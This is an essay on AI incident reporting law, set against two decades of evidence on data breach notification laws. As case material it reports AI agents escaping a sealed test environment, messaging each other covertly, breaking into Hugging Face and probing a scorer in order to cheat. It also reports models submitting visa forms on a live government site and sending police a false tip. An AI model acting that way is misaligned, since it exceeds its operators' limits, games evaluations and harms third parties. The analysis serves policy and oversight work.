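# What data breach notification laws teach about designing AI incident reporting

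## How a reporting duty is built, and which AI rules now exist

A breach notification law requires an organisation that has lost control of personal data to tell the people affected, a public authority, or both. California passed the first in 2002, and it came into force in July 2003. All fifty US states now have such a law, and so do the European Union and many countries elsewhere.

Since 2025, the same kind of duty has begun to appear for artificial intelligence. An AI incident is, broadly, an event in which an AI system's behaviour, failure or misuse causes harm or breaks a limit set for it. Each statute requires companies to report a narrower class of events. The drafters of such a rule must decide what triggers a report, who judges whether the trigger has been met, how quickly the report must arrive and who can read it. Legislators have answered these questions for data breaches in several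 different ways, and two decades of results are available to study.

### How breach laws began and spread

The Californian statute, known as SB 1386, applied to state agencies and to any business operating in California that held computerised personal data. If an unauthorised person acquired the data, or the holder had reason to believe so, the holder had to tell the Californians concerned. The statute defined personal data narrowly, as a name together with a Social Security number, a driving licence number, or a bank or card number with its access code, and only where these were unencrypted. The legislature had a recent example from the spring of 2002, when an intruder got into a state computer holding the payroll records of California's own employees, who heard about it weeks later.

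For two years California was almost the only state with a breach notification law. Then in early 2005 ChoicePoint, a company that collected and sold personal records, admitted that fraudsters posing as ordinary clients had obtained data on well over 100,000 people. It wrote first to Californians, because only California's law required it to notify anyone, and people elsewhere wanted to know why they had heard nothing. Other states passed their own versions over the following years, ending with Alabama in 2018.

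Congress has never passed a general breach notification law. *Breach Notification Laws*, a reference page on the news site DataBreaches.net, attributes this to a standoff between defenders of the stronger state laws, who oppose any federal law that would override them, and large companies, which will support only a federal law that does so and that gives individuals no right to sue. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, by Merken and Scarcella (2026) for Reuters, describes the result as fifty sets of requirements that differ by state and no comprehensive federal one. The same dispute is now under way over AI.

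The federal government instead has rules for particular industries, and these vary more than the state laws. Telephone companies have had to report breaches of customer records to the Secret Service and the FBI since 2007. Since May 2022, banks have had to tell their regulator about computer incidents serious enough to threaten their operations or lock customers out of their accounts, even if no personal data goes missing. Health providers have a breach rule under the medical privacy statute HIPAA, and companies that keep personal health records outside HIPAA are regulated by the Federal Trade Commission.

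The European Union has one law for nearly all organisations, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. An organisation that controls personal data must notify its national data protection authority of a breach unless it is unlikely to put people at risk, and must also tell those people when the risk is high.

### The parts of a duty

These laws all have the same parts in the same order, though their texts look very different. Suppose someone copies an online shop's customer database, which holds 40,000 names, home addresses and card numbers with their security codes.

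The event occurs when the thief copies the data, whether or not anyone notices. Nothing at the shop looks different the next morning, because the original data is still there.

A company detects a breach after it happens, sometimes months after, when an engineer spots an odd transfer in the logs or a bank traces fraudulent payments back to the company. Until then a reporting duty has little effect, because a company can't report what it doesn't know about. Worse, a duty that begins only when the company learns of a breach gives it a reason not to look very hard. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) raises a version of this problem for AI: if a developer has to report only what its own risk assessments find, and the law sets no minimum for those assessments, the developer does best by assessing less.

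Next the shop has to compare what it knows with the trigger, the event or condition that creates the duty. Under California's original law, the trigger is roughly that an outsider got hold of names together with usable card numbers. Under other laws, the shop must also consider whether harm is likely.

Answering those questions is the assessment, and in practice the shop nearly always does it. Its lawyers and security staff argue over whether the intruder copied the database or only reached it, and whether the encryption held. A legislature can change either the trigger or the assessment without changing the other. It could, for example, keep the trigger and give the decision to a regulator. US securities rules instead rely heavily on the company's own judgment. A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident if it determines that the incident is material to investors.

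The statute also has to specify which event starts the reporting period. A company might suffer a theft in March, discover it in June and have its lawyers conclude in July that it counts as a breach, so two laws that allow the same number of days can produce reports months apart if they count from different events.

The last part of a reporting duty is the report itself and a recipient who acts on it. A letter to customers should tell them to cancel their cards. A filing with a state attorney general is more likely to give the number of residents affected and the steps the shop has taken. Some duties lack this part. The federal student-records law, FERPA, requires a school to note in a student's file the date the record got out, but does not require it to tell the student or the Department of Education. Arnold and Llerena worry about a milder form of this problem in AI, where reports might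 go to a state agency with limited authority to act on them, and society would get little benefit from the effort of collecting them.

The order matters because a failure at an early step makes the later ones irrelevant. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped a sealed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own models as the cause five days later. The event was therefore detected, but Arnold and Llerena doubt that it met the trigger in the state AI laws, which mostly requires death, injury or enormous damage. If they are right, no reporting deadline ever applied under those laws, and a shorter one would have made no difference. Much of what the public knows about the escape comes from what OpenAI chose to publish.

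### What a report is for

A reporting duty can serve three purposes. It can let victims protect themselves, as when the shop's customers cancel their cards. It can deter carelessness, because the shop may guard its database better to avoid paying for 40,000 embarrassing letters and losing customers. And it can inform authorities, who may notice that six shops using the same payment software lost data in the same week.

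One report can do some of each, but the purposes call for different designs. Victims need to hear directly, in plain language, about something they can act on. A report deters only if it has consequences for the company, which usually means that other people find out. An authority looking for patterns benefits from many reports, including routine ones, and can keep them confidential. California's first law was almost entirely about victims. It required notice to residents but not to any regulator. Since 2012, a breach affecting more than 500 residents has also required sending a copy of the notice to the attorney general. The federal banking rule, by contrast, is mainly about informing regulators.

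The AI rules are similar in purpose to the banking rule. New York's legislature states in its bill, as published by the State Senate, that timely reports are essential for authorities to learn promptly of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". Arnold and Llerena start from the fact that AI companies know more about their technology than governments do. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of California's law, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early risks entrenching bad policy and waiting leaves society exposed. They say the law is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence.

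New York's and Illinois's reporting sections require developers to send incident reports to state officials and, where someone is in imminent danger, to an appropriate authority such as the police. Neither section requires the developer to notify the people harmed. The laws do use fines as a deterrent, but they fine a developer for failing to report, making misleading statements or breaking its own published safety rules. The reporting duty carries no penalty for the incident itself. These laws should therefore be judged by whether officials learn things they would not otherwise have known, rather than by whether the laws do what a breach letter does.

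### The AI rules as of December 2026

Some AI incidents already fall under older law. If an AI company loses personal data, the breach statutes apply, and if it is publicly listed, the securities rule applies too. But Merken and Scarcella write that a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear obligation to disclose it when there is no data breach, investor impact, consumer harm or industry-specific rule. The table lists the rules and proposals aimed specifically at AI.

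| Rule | Who it covers | Legal status | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations; extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | In force | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same thresholds | Enacted | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | Enacted; signed 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; safety-framework and audit duties 1 January 2028 |
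| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | In force | 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Providers that sign it | Voluntary; a way to show compliance with the Act | Published July 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Enacted; the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules | 2 August 2026 in the original text |
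| AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) | Developers that the US Commerce Department would designate | Bill, June 2026 | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Companies that train models above a computing threshold; extra duties by revenue and AI spending | Bill, July 2026 | None |
| NIST, NSA and CISA practices | Organisations that choose to follow them | Voluntary guidance | October 2026 |

The three state laws are largely the same. California's came first, after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a more demanding bill in 2024, and it was scaled back before it passed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from the month before the law was signed, reports that the sponsors dropped mandatory independent audits, raised the revenue threshold for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million, and lowered the maximum fine from $10 million to $1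 million. New York and Illinois then adopted definitions so similar that the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) says the laws appear intentionally coordinated. Illinois also restored the audits, becoming the first state to require them. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which compares the three laws, considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

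All three apply to a "frontier developer", meaning a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Illinois's text counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning or other material modification. In New York, every frontier developer has to report incidents, whatever its revenue, as the law firm Davis Polk points out. Press accounts, such as Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), tend to describe the law as covering developers with $500 million in revenue, but that threshold is for registration.

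The penalty clause in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies only to large developers, and so does New York's, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A smaller frontier developer in either state therefore has a duty to report but faces no fine under these acts for ignoring it. Such developers could exist, because although training at that scale is expensive, a start-up could pay for it with investors' money while having almost no revenue.

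The state AI laws cover far fewer organizations than breach laws, which apply to anyone who holds the data, even an online shop. The AI laws apply only to those who train frontier models, so a hospital or bank that just uses an AI agent does not have to report under them, even if the agent causes serious harm.

EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's new oversight office, part of the state's Department of Financial Services, opened a registration portal on 10 November, and that the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act a week later. A successor already under discussion would include independent audits, more power for regulators to examine how companies develop models, and possibly limits on computing resources, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). Reports go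 to the Office of Emergency Services in California, and to the emergency management agency and the attorney general in Illinois.

#### Federal bills and the threat to the state laws

Neither federal bill had become law by mid-September 2026, when Merken and Scarcella found no federal statute aimed specifically at developers of highly capable AI. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), introduced by Representative Nathaniel Moran, contains no computing threshold. It would give the Commerce Department 180 days to decide which models and developers could pose significant risks to national security or public safety, giving particular weight to models' capabilities. The bill could also cover a company that substantially modifies someone else's model, which matters if dangerous capabilities can be added after training.

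The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Representative Jay Obernolte, follows the state laws much more closely and borrows a lot of their wording. But it defines a large developer differently, as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. That definition comes closer to covering well-funded start-ups, although it would still exclude one with no revenue.

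The FRONTIER Act would also override state laws on transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post on the bill. The post notes that the sponsor's own summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws among those the bill would displace. It also warns that nothing ties the override to the new federal duties, so if a court struck down the duties, the override could survive and leave no reporting rule at the federal or state level.

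In December 2025, President Trump warned states against regulating AI, but six months later *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) found that they were increasingly doing so while Congress stalled. The state laws do offer developers a way to avoid reporting twice. Under *Section 1422 Reporting* (New York State Senate, 2026), the office may designate a federal standard that is at least roughly as strict as New York's. A developer that meets that standard satisfies the state's reporting duty, provided it sends the state copies of its reports. Illinois has a similar clause but will accept only a federal standard that also requires independent audits.

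#### The two European duties

Europe has one reporting duty for the makers of the most capable models and another for the makers of AI products in sensitive uses. Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American state threshold. Their providers must report what the Act calls "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office. The Code of Practice describes how to do so.

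This duty has applied for over a year, but its scope is disputed. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public repository of software packages, and suggests that uncertainty about the duty's scope may be part of the reason.

Article 73 is the closest thing in the table to a breach law, because it depends on how the AI is used and can apply to a fairly ordinary company. Providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring or credit-scoring software, report to the national market surveillance authority. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules that determine which systems are high-risk and what their makers must do, to December 2027 at the latest for uses like these and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 73 is in a different chapter of the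 Act, but it binds only providers of high-risk systems, so it will apply to almost no one until the classification rules take effect. Reports may therefore begin well after the original date of 2 August 2026.

#### Voluntary American guidance

The October 2026 practices come from the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA, and create no legal duty. They define a term that the statutes lack, "SI control incident", meaning significant uninstructed actions by an AI agent that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. The Hugging Face break-in seems likely to qualify. The guidance could acquire some legal force because New York and Illinois both allow a federal guidance document to serve as the substitute standard. It would have to match the state's reporting requirements and, in Illinois, the audit requirements too.

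## What breach notification has been measured to achieve

Most of the measured effects of breach notification laws are small. Later studies usually cite a 6% fall in identity theft. Researchers disagree on whether the laws made breaches rarer, and customers and investors seem to punish a breached company only briefly, if at all. Identity theft fell further where companies also had to notify a state regulator, which is the most encouraging result for anyone drafting an AI rule.

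### How to isolate the effect of a law

Reported identity theft in the United States rose for most of the 2000s, so a simple before-and-after comparison would make almost any breach law look harmful. Because states passed their laws in different years, researchers instead compare changes in states that had a law with changes in states that did not. Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, illustrates the method with Colorado, which had adopted a law, and New Mexico, which had not. Between 2006 and 2007, identity theft reports per 100,000 people fell from 92.5 to 89 in Colorado and rose from 83 to 87.5 in New Mexico. If Colorado's rate would otherwise have risen by 4.5, as New Mexico's did, instead of falling by 3.5, the law prevented about 8 reports per 100,000 people.

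This method, called difference-in-differences, means little if the two states were already on different paths. Kesari's own estimates therefore use synthetic controls, which compare each state that has a law with a weighted blend of states without one, chosen to match that state's record in the years before the law.

Comparisons between states with and without these laws can be biased in other ways. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) found no sign that states with more identity theft legislated sooner, which could have skewed the comparison. National companies may improve their security everywhere once a few states have laws, which also helps the comparison states and makes the effect look smaller than it is. Publicity about a new law may prompt victims to report thefts they would otherwise have ignored. Romanosky and colleagues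 tried to correct for this by counting mentions of "identity theft" in two newspapers per state, and their result held. However, they used a standard regression that Kesari warns can mislead when states adopt laws at different times. It partly compares late adopters with early ones, whose own figures may still be changing because of their laws.

The worst problem with counting breaches, rather than identity thefts, is that a notification law can change how many breaches are disclosed as well as how many occur. Suppose companies in a state suffer 100 breaches a year and disclose 20. A law passes, security improves, and the next year they suffer 80 and disclose 60. Breaches have fallen by a fifth, but the public count has tripled. Romanosky and colleagues concluded that breach counts were unlikely to be useful and measured identity theft instead.

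### Whether victims act on a notice

Romanosky and colleagues studied the complaints that identity theft victims in all fifty states filed with the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, by which time 45 states had notification laws. They controlled for income, unemployment, population and other kinds of fraud. In a working version of the study, adopting a law reduced reported identity theft by 5.7% (95% confidence interval 1.7% to 9.8%). The estimate in the published version was 6.1%. An earlier draft, with data only up to 2007, had found a reduction of just 2%, as the security writer Bruce Schneier reported in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*. The effect is probably real, but estimates of its size have changed with the data.

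Kesari estimates 5.6% for a basic law, using synthetic controls and about twenty years of the same kind of complaint data. The agreement between the two studies offers limited reassurance, because both depend on victims complaining to the authorities, and most crime goes unreported.

The effect also seems surprisingly large for a law that requires companies to send letters. The percentage applies to all reported identity theft, but a breach law can affect only the cases that begin with a company losing data. Two studies that Romanosky and colleagues cite trace roughly 27% and 35% of cases to businesses. If the whole fall came from those cases, they must have dropped by about 16% to 22%.

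The measured effect is especially large given that many recipients of breach notices do nothing. After the ChoicePoint breach, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people notified signed up for free credit monitoring. In a survey for the Federal Trade Commission, 44% of identity theft victims had ignored breach letters. Uptake was higher in a 2008 survey, where 47% of respondents had used free or subsidised monitoring, although 77% said they worried about losing their personal information. Romanosky and colleagues, who collected these figures, suggest that people underestimate their own risk or decide that precautions aren't worth the trouble.

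A credit freeze, one of the better precautions, blocks lenders' new credit requests so that a thief can't open an account in the victim's name. Credit agencies could charge for a freeze, and often charged again to lift it, until a federal law made freezes free in September 2018 (Hayes, 2020, *Comparative Analysis of Data Breach Laws*). All the figures above are older than that, so people may be more willing to act now.

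The letters may be part of the problem. In *Proving Limits of State Data Breach Notification Laws*, Bisogni (2016) read 445 notices that companies sent in 2014, taken from the websites of four state attorneys general. Some companies assured customers that they had no reason to believe anyone had misused the data, which is comforting but gives customers little reason to call their bank. Only 166 letters gave both the date of the breach and the date the company discovered it, and 70 gave neither. The gap between the breach and the letter, where Bisogni could calculate it, averaged more than four months, which leaves a thief plenty of time to use or sell a card number.

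Critics have long warned of notice fatigue, in which people who receive too many warnings stop reading them. The evidence for it is indirect. Romanosky and colleagues found a statistically significant fall in identity theft of about 3% one year after the adoption of a notification law, but no significant effect from eighteen months onwards. They wondered whether people had become desensitised. But the later estimate was still a fall of 2.4%, which is too close to the earlier one to show that the effect had faded.

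Kesari offers a stronger hint of notification fatigue, finding that identity theft reports rose by 4.9% where companies had to notify people even about breaches they judged to be low-risk. Fatigue could explain the increase, but the extra letters may instead have led more people to report thefts that would have happened anyway. Kesari finds little support for this second explanation. Neither study observed whether anyone read the letters.

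Breaches also cause harms other than identity theft, and these are harder to count. Pang and Vance (2025), in *Breached and Denied*, describe how the hotel company Marriott fought a lawsuit over a 2018 breach affecting more than 130 million people. Marriott argued that nobody could demonstrate economic harm to the people affected.

### Whether companies invest to avoid a notice

A company might improve its security to avoid having to send breach notification letters. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms' Investment* (Murciano-Goroff, 2019) tested this by looking at the age of the software that runs company websites. Old versions have known security holes, and the Internet Archive's saved pages usually record which version a site was using.

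Murciano-Goroff collected these records for 213,810 companies, then compared Californian firms with firms elsewhere around the time of California's first law. The comparison used only local businesses such as restaurants, florists and nursing homes, because a florist in Ohio is unlikely to hold Californians' data. The law led Californian firms to run software that was 1.8% to 2.8% newer, a difference of perhaps ten days to two weeks.

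That would do little to prevent hacks. Companies with older software were hacked more often, but the difference was small. For a busy health-care website, the predicted chance of a publicised hack in a given year rises from about 1% with month-old software to 1.4% with year-old software.

Companies seem to respond more when the law exempts them from notification for taking a specific step. Murciano-Goroff cites Miller and Tucker's finding that hospitals encrypted more of their data in states that exempted encrypted data from notification. Such an exemption can be too broad. Many state laws did not specify whether it still applied when a thief took the encryption key along with the data. Kesari finds that identity theft reports fell by about 11% in states that closed this gap.

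Breaches should have become rarer if security had improved much overall, but two studies disagree on whether they did. Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no decrease in the number or size of breaches after states adopted laws, and no later decrease in misuse of the data. *Privacy Breaches and the Effect of Customer Notification* (2024) found a significant fall in breaches at firms subject to the laws. Those firms were also more likely to appoint executives with IT expertise and to fix weaknesses in their IT controls.

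The visibility problem affects how to read both. Vaaler's 2023 slides, *State Breach Notification Laws Aren't Working. But They Could*, list the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse as the source of the breach counts. That database began in 2005, two years after California's law took effect and just as other states were starting to follow, so it has little or no data on the early states from before their laws. Increased disclosure after a law took effect could also hide a real improvement, so the null result doesn't show that the laws failed.

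For the same reason, a measured fall is more impressive than it first appears, unless companies had become better at keeping breaches quiet. In a 2013 poll of 200 security professionals that Bisogni cites, 57% had experienced a breach that they did not disclose.

#### What a breach costs a company

Fear of embarrassment motivates companies to protect data only if the embarrassment costs them money. Researchers usually test this by comparing a company's share price on the day of the announcement with the price expected from the wider market's movement. One such study, summarised by Bisogni and by Romanosky and colleagues, found a 0.6% fall that day, which did not last. The retailer TJX spent $178 million on a breach involving more than 47 million customer records, and a year later its quarterly profits were up 47%.

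Losing customers is not much more of a threat to breached companies. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) examines twenty weeks of debit card sales at 302 stores of Home Depot, the home improvement chain that lost 56 million card numbers in 2014. Of these stores, 188 had a branch of the rival chain Lowe's within three miles, so their customers could easily switch, and 114 did not. If customers were punishing Home Depot, the stores near a Lowe's should have done worse than the others after the news broke, but they didn't.

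The sales figures were noisy, however, and could not rule out a loss of as much as 18%. The count of store visits is more convincing because it rules out a relative fall of more than about 5%. A journalist, Brian Krebs, reported the breach before the company had said anything, so this tests the effect of publicity rather than of a legal notice.

A breach's effect on a firm's brand may depend on the size of the breach. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, studied 43 breached firms and found that measures of brand strength and familiarity rose by 13% to 22% after an average-sized breach but fell by 14% to 18% after the 11 largest (FDD 2020). With so few firms, the exact numbers deserve little trust, but it is plausible that a routine breach mostly gives a firm publicity.

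The best evidence that companies respond to breach notification laws comes from financial markets. Ashraf and Sunder (2023), in *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?*, found that the cost of equity, roughly the return investors demand for holding a company's shares, fell after states passed these laws. Companies also became more likely to increase cybersecurity investment. The cost of equity fell less for firms that had already taken steps to manage the risk, as one would expect if the laws mainly changed the behavior of firms that had not.

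*Data breaches and corporate liquidity management* found that companies held more cash after the laws passed, which suggests that managers expected breaches to cost them more. The two results fit reasonably well with the explanation that managers faced higher costs from breaches and spent money to avoid them, and that investors approved.

### Whether authorities learn from the reports

Some state laws require companies to notify a regulator as well as the people affected, and states added that requirement at different times. Kesari estimated its effect separately from the effects of other common provisions.

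| Provision | Change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Basic duty to notify the people affected | −5.6% |
| Individuals may sue | −3.4% |
| Notice to credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Fixed time limit for notice | −9.3% |
| Notice to a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Notice when a thief could decrypt encrypted data | −11.5% |
| No exemption for breaches the company judges low-risk | +4.9% |

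These figures can't be added together, because a state that introduced one provision may well have introduced others at the same time. Results also varied a lot between states, and some showed the opposite effect. The estimate for time limits is the least reliable, because its synthetic states matched the real ones least closely on average. Romanosky and colleagues found no extra benefit from stricter laws, but they defined "stricter" as a low threshold, broad coverage and a right to sue, and did not test notice to regulators.

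Kesari says the method can't separate the possible mechanisms behind the regulator result. Authorities may learn from a pool of reports, or companies may improve their security because they fear the attorney general, even if nobody in that office ever compares two reports. Attorneys general can investigate companies and take them to court, as they did with Uber, which paid $148 million to settle a case over a breach.

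Bisogni found that companies took an average of 158 days to discover hacking or malware but only 18 days to notice a lost or stolen device. This difference appears only when many notification letters are compared, and it suggests that hacking victims need better detection more than faster letters.

This kind of analysis depends on published notification letters, and in 2014 only four of the eighteen states that required notice to the attorney general published them. Those four states had about 15% of US residents, but their letters covered 57% of the breaches publicly known that year. National breaches, which affect residents of every state, inflate that share, but Bisogni reasonably suspects that many local breaches elsewhere never became public. Greenwood and Vaaler likewise suggest that poor dissemination of information to the public and inconsistent standards may explain why they found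 no effect.

### Which route could work for AI

Someone whose card number has been stolen can cancel the card, but it is much less clear what a member of the public should do on learning that a model deceived its testers or escaped a sealed environment. They could stop using the model, but that wouldn't protect them if the danger comes from other people's use of it. Even breach victims, who had a clear remedy, often ignored it. So the public loses fairly little because New York and Illinois don't require notice to the people harmed, at least where those people could not act on it.

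Organisations can use a notice differently from individual customers. A business that runs an AI agent can reduce its permissions, go back to an earlier version or search its logs for the same behaviour. A platform in Hugging Face's position can replace its access keys and check what the intruder touched. Another developer can run the same test on its own models. Organisations need technical details quickly, so a useful notice for them would look more like a software security advisory than a letter to customers.

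Reputational pressure might also work for AI incident reporting, but the breach evidence is not a strong reason to rely on it. Ordinary breaches cost companies little, and the incidents that damaged their brands were very large ones that would probably have made the news anyway. The state AI laws also send reports to officials, so customers don't see the reports and can't react to them. AI incidents could affect reputations differently. Business customers might leave a developer whose agents had broken into another company, or they might conclude that its agents were very capable.

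Reporting to authorities has the best support, but only when the authority can act on the reports. Kesari's result comes from regulators that can investigate and sue, which lends weight to Arnold and Llerena's worry about sending AI reports to an agency with limited authority. Illinois, where the attorney general also receives reports, is closer than California to the arrangement Kesari measured.

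It will be harder to establish whether any of this works for AI than it was for breaches. The three state laws cover largely the same small group of developers, so researchers will have no unaffected group to compare them with. There is also no obvious equivalent of the identity theft complaints, which measured harm without relying on companies to report their own failures. The number of reports may well rise when the New York and Illinois duties begin, but that will be almost no evidence of whether incidents have become more common. A better test would be to take incidents that journalists, victims or outside testers uncover and check how many the developers had already reported.

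## What breach laws assume and AI incidents often lack

Breach laws can take a lot for granted because data breaches are so similar. When a thief copies the online shop's customer database, the stolen data is of a kind the statute already lists, names with usable card numbers. The loss can be counted, in this case as 40,000 records. The shop can look up whom to notify in the same database, and it has to send the letters because it held the data. The theft also began and ended at particular times, which the shop's logs may well show.

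Real breaches often don't fit all five assumptions. Companies sometimes never find out how many records a thief copied, for example, and a contractor may have been holding the records. But the assumptions hold often enough for the laws to work, whereas in an AI incident all five can be false.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of how well OpenAI's models could find and exploit security flaws. They acted autonomously on a computer over many steps, and each was supposed to work without internet access or contact with the others. OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards on its released models to measure their full ability. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. Agents that were stuck found ways to exchange messages and get online, then searched Hugging Face's systems for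 answers and for information about how the scoring worked.

The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in OpenAI's training runs start leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. An internal team sees some of this late in the month. |
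| 4–8 July | The agents' activity knocks out an internal service. Security staff rebuild it, unaware of how much the agents have been communicating, and testing resumes. |
| From 10 July | Agents obtain access to Hugging Face and spread through its systems over the weekend. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, which has detected and stopped the intrusion, discloses it without knowing whose agents were responsible. |
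| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to agents active on its own network, and then to the connection with Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and the public. |

Hugging Face, the victim, found the intrusion first. It reported that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that its services used. It found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform. The agents also copied some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists, and it advised its users to replace their own access tokens as a precaution.

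In an update a week after its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) reported that its agents had also accessed four accounts on four other services. OpenAI's own research systems were compromised, but the company reported no effect on its customers' data.

Outside investigators confirmed part of this account. Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to METR (2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it into accepting answers they had obtained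 by cheating. OpenAI found this was pointless, because its version of the scorer didn't make the check the agents were worried about.

The investigation covered the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July. It did not examine how far the security compromise went or whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. The public therefore has independent evidence about what the agents were trying to do, but relies mostly on the companies' own accounts of what was lost.

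Breach law fits these facts badly. Test answers and a company's internal credentials are not personal data, and counting them is a poor way to measure the damage. Only OpenAI's logs could show which other services its agents had entered, so Hugging Face could not have listed all the victims. It is also debatable whether the incident started in May, when agents first got online, or in July, when they first entered someone else's systems.

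The biggest mismatch is over who must give notice. Breach laws put that duty on the organisation that held the data. If the agents had taken customers' personal details, Hugging Face would have had to notify those customers, even though it was the injured party. The same laws would not have required OpenAI, which ran the agents, to tell Hugging Face anything. Whether the state AI laws required OpenAI to report to officials is disputed.

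### Incidents in which nothing is stolen

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how another AI developer, Anthropic, tested a model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there, one in May and 19 in August. A State Department official said that the department had processed none of them and that its systems were never compromised (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*).

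No data left the State Department, and anyone could use the form. The model put false information into a government system, which a law about lost data is not designed to catch. Another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, which could waste detectives' time or point them at the wrong person without anyone losing a record.

Such events fit the category of "control incident" in federal guidance. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) uses the term to cover significant uninstructed actions that compromise an operator's limits or oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. The incident need not affect anyone outside the company.

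Under the guidance, the AI system is the source of a control incident, while a computer system or the information on it is the target of a cybersecurity incident. One event can be both, as at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents were the source and Hugging Face's servers were the target. The visa applications seem to be only a control incident, and Hoefer reads them that way. The guidance also gives examples outside computing, such as an agent that makes unauthorised payments or moves physical machinery.

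This definition replaces the breach statutes' list of data types with the limits an operator has set. This is sensible because the operator should know its own limits and can check its logs against them. But it also gives operators a reason to set fewer limits, since an agent with fewer limits has fewer to break. The definition reduces this problem by including implicit limits, but companies can argue about what those were.

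They can also disagree about what counts as "significant". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the cases it covers, including sensitive forms submitted on real websites, as having minimal real-world impact. But the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, called the episode "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government and other systems.

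### Harm spread over many people

A biased decision system can do a lot of damage without producing any event that looks like an incident. Suppose employers use an AI tool to screen 40,000 job applicants over the age of fifty. A fair process would have invited 10% of them to interview, but the tool invites 9%. As a result, 400 people miss out on an interview, but nobody can tell which of the 36,400 rejected applicants they are. A letter to everyone rejected would concern a real loss for only about one recipient in ninety, whereas if a shop notifies 40,000 customers that their card numbers were stolen, the letter concerns a real loss for all of them.

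If a chatbot sometimes tells people to stop taking a medicine they need, the harm depends on who follows the advice, and it may happen weeks later in someone's home. The developer might have a record of the conversation but not of what the person did next. It is also hard to say when the incident began, because the fault may have been there since training, but nobody was hurt until someone acted on the advice.

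European law comes closest to covering such cases. As *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) explains, the AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes infringements of fundamental rights, alongside death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious harm to property. A discriminatory hiring tool could plausibly qualify, but someone has to discover the discrimination first, which is possible only by comparing thousands of decisions.

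The main requirement here should probably be regular measurement, such as acceptance rates by age and sex, rather than incident reporting. A company would have to produce these measurements whether or not it thought anything had gone wrong. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reporting for models that companies use internally, partly because it costs less. The case for it seems even stronger for biased decisions, which never produce the moment of discovery that an incident report depends on. For bad advice, drug regulation is a better model than data protection. Drug regulators collect reports of suspected side effects from doctors and patients and look for patterns, without first having to prove what caused each one.

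### Attributing an action to a model

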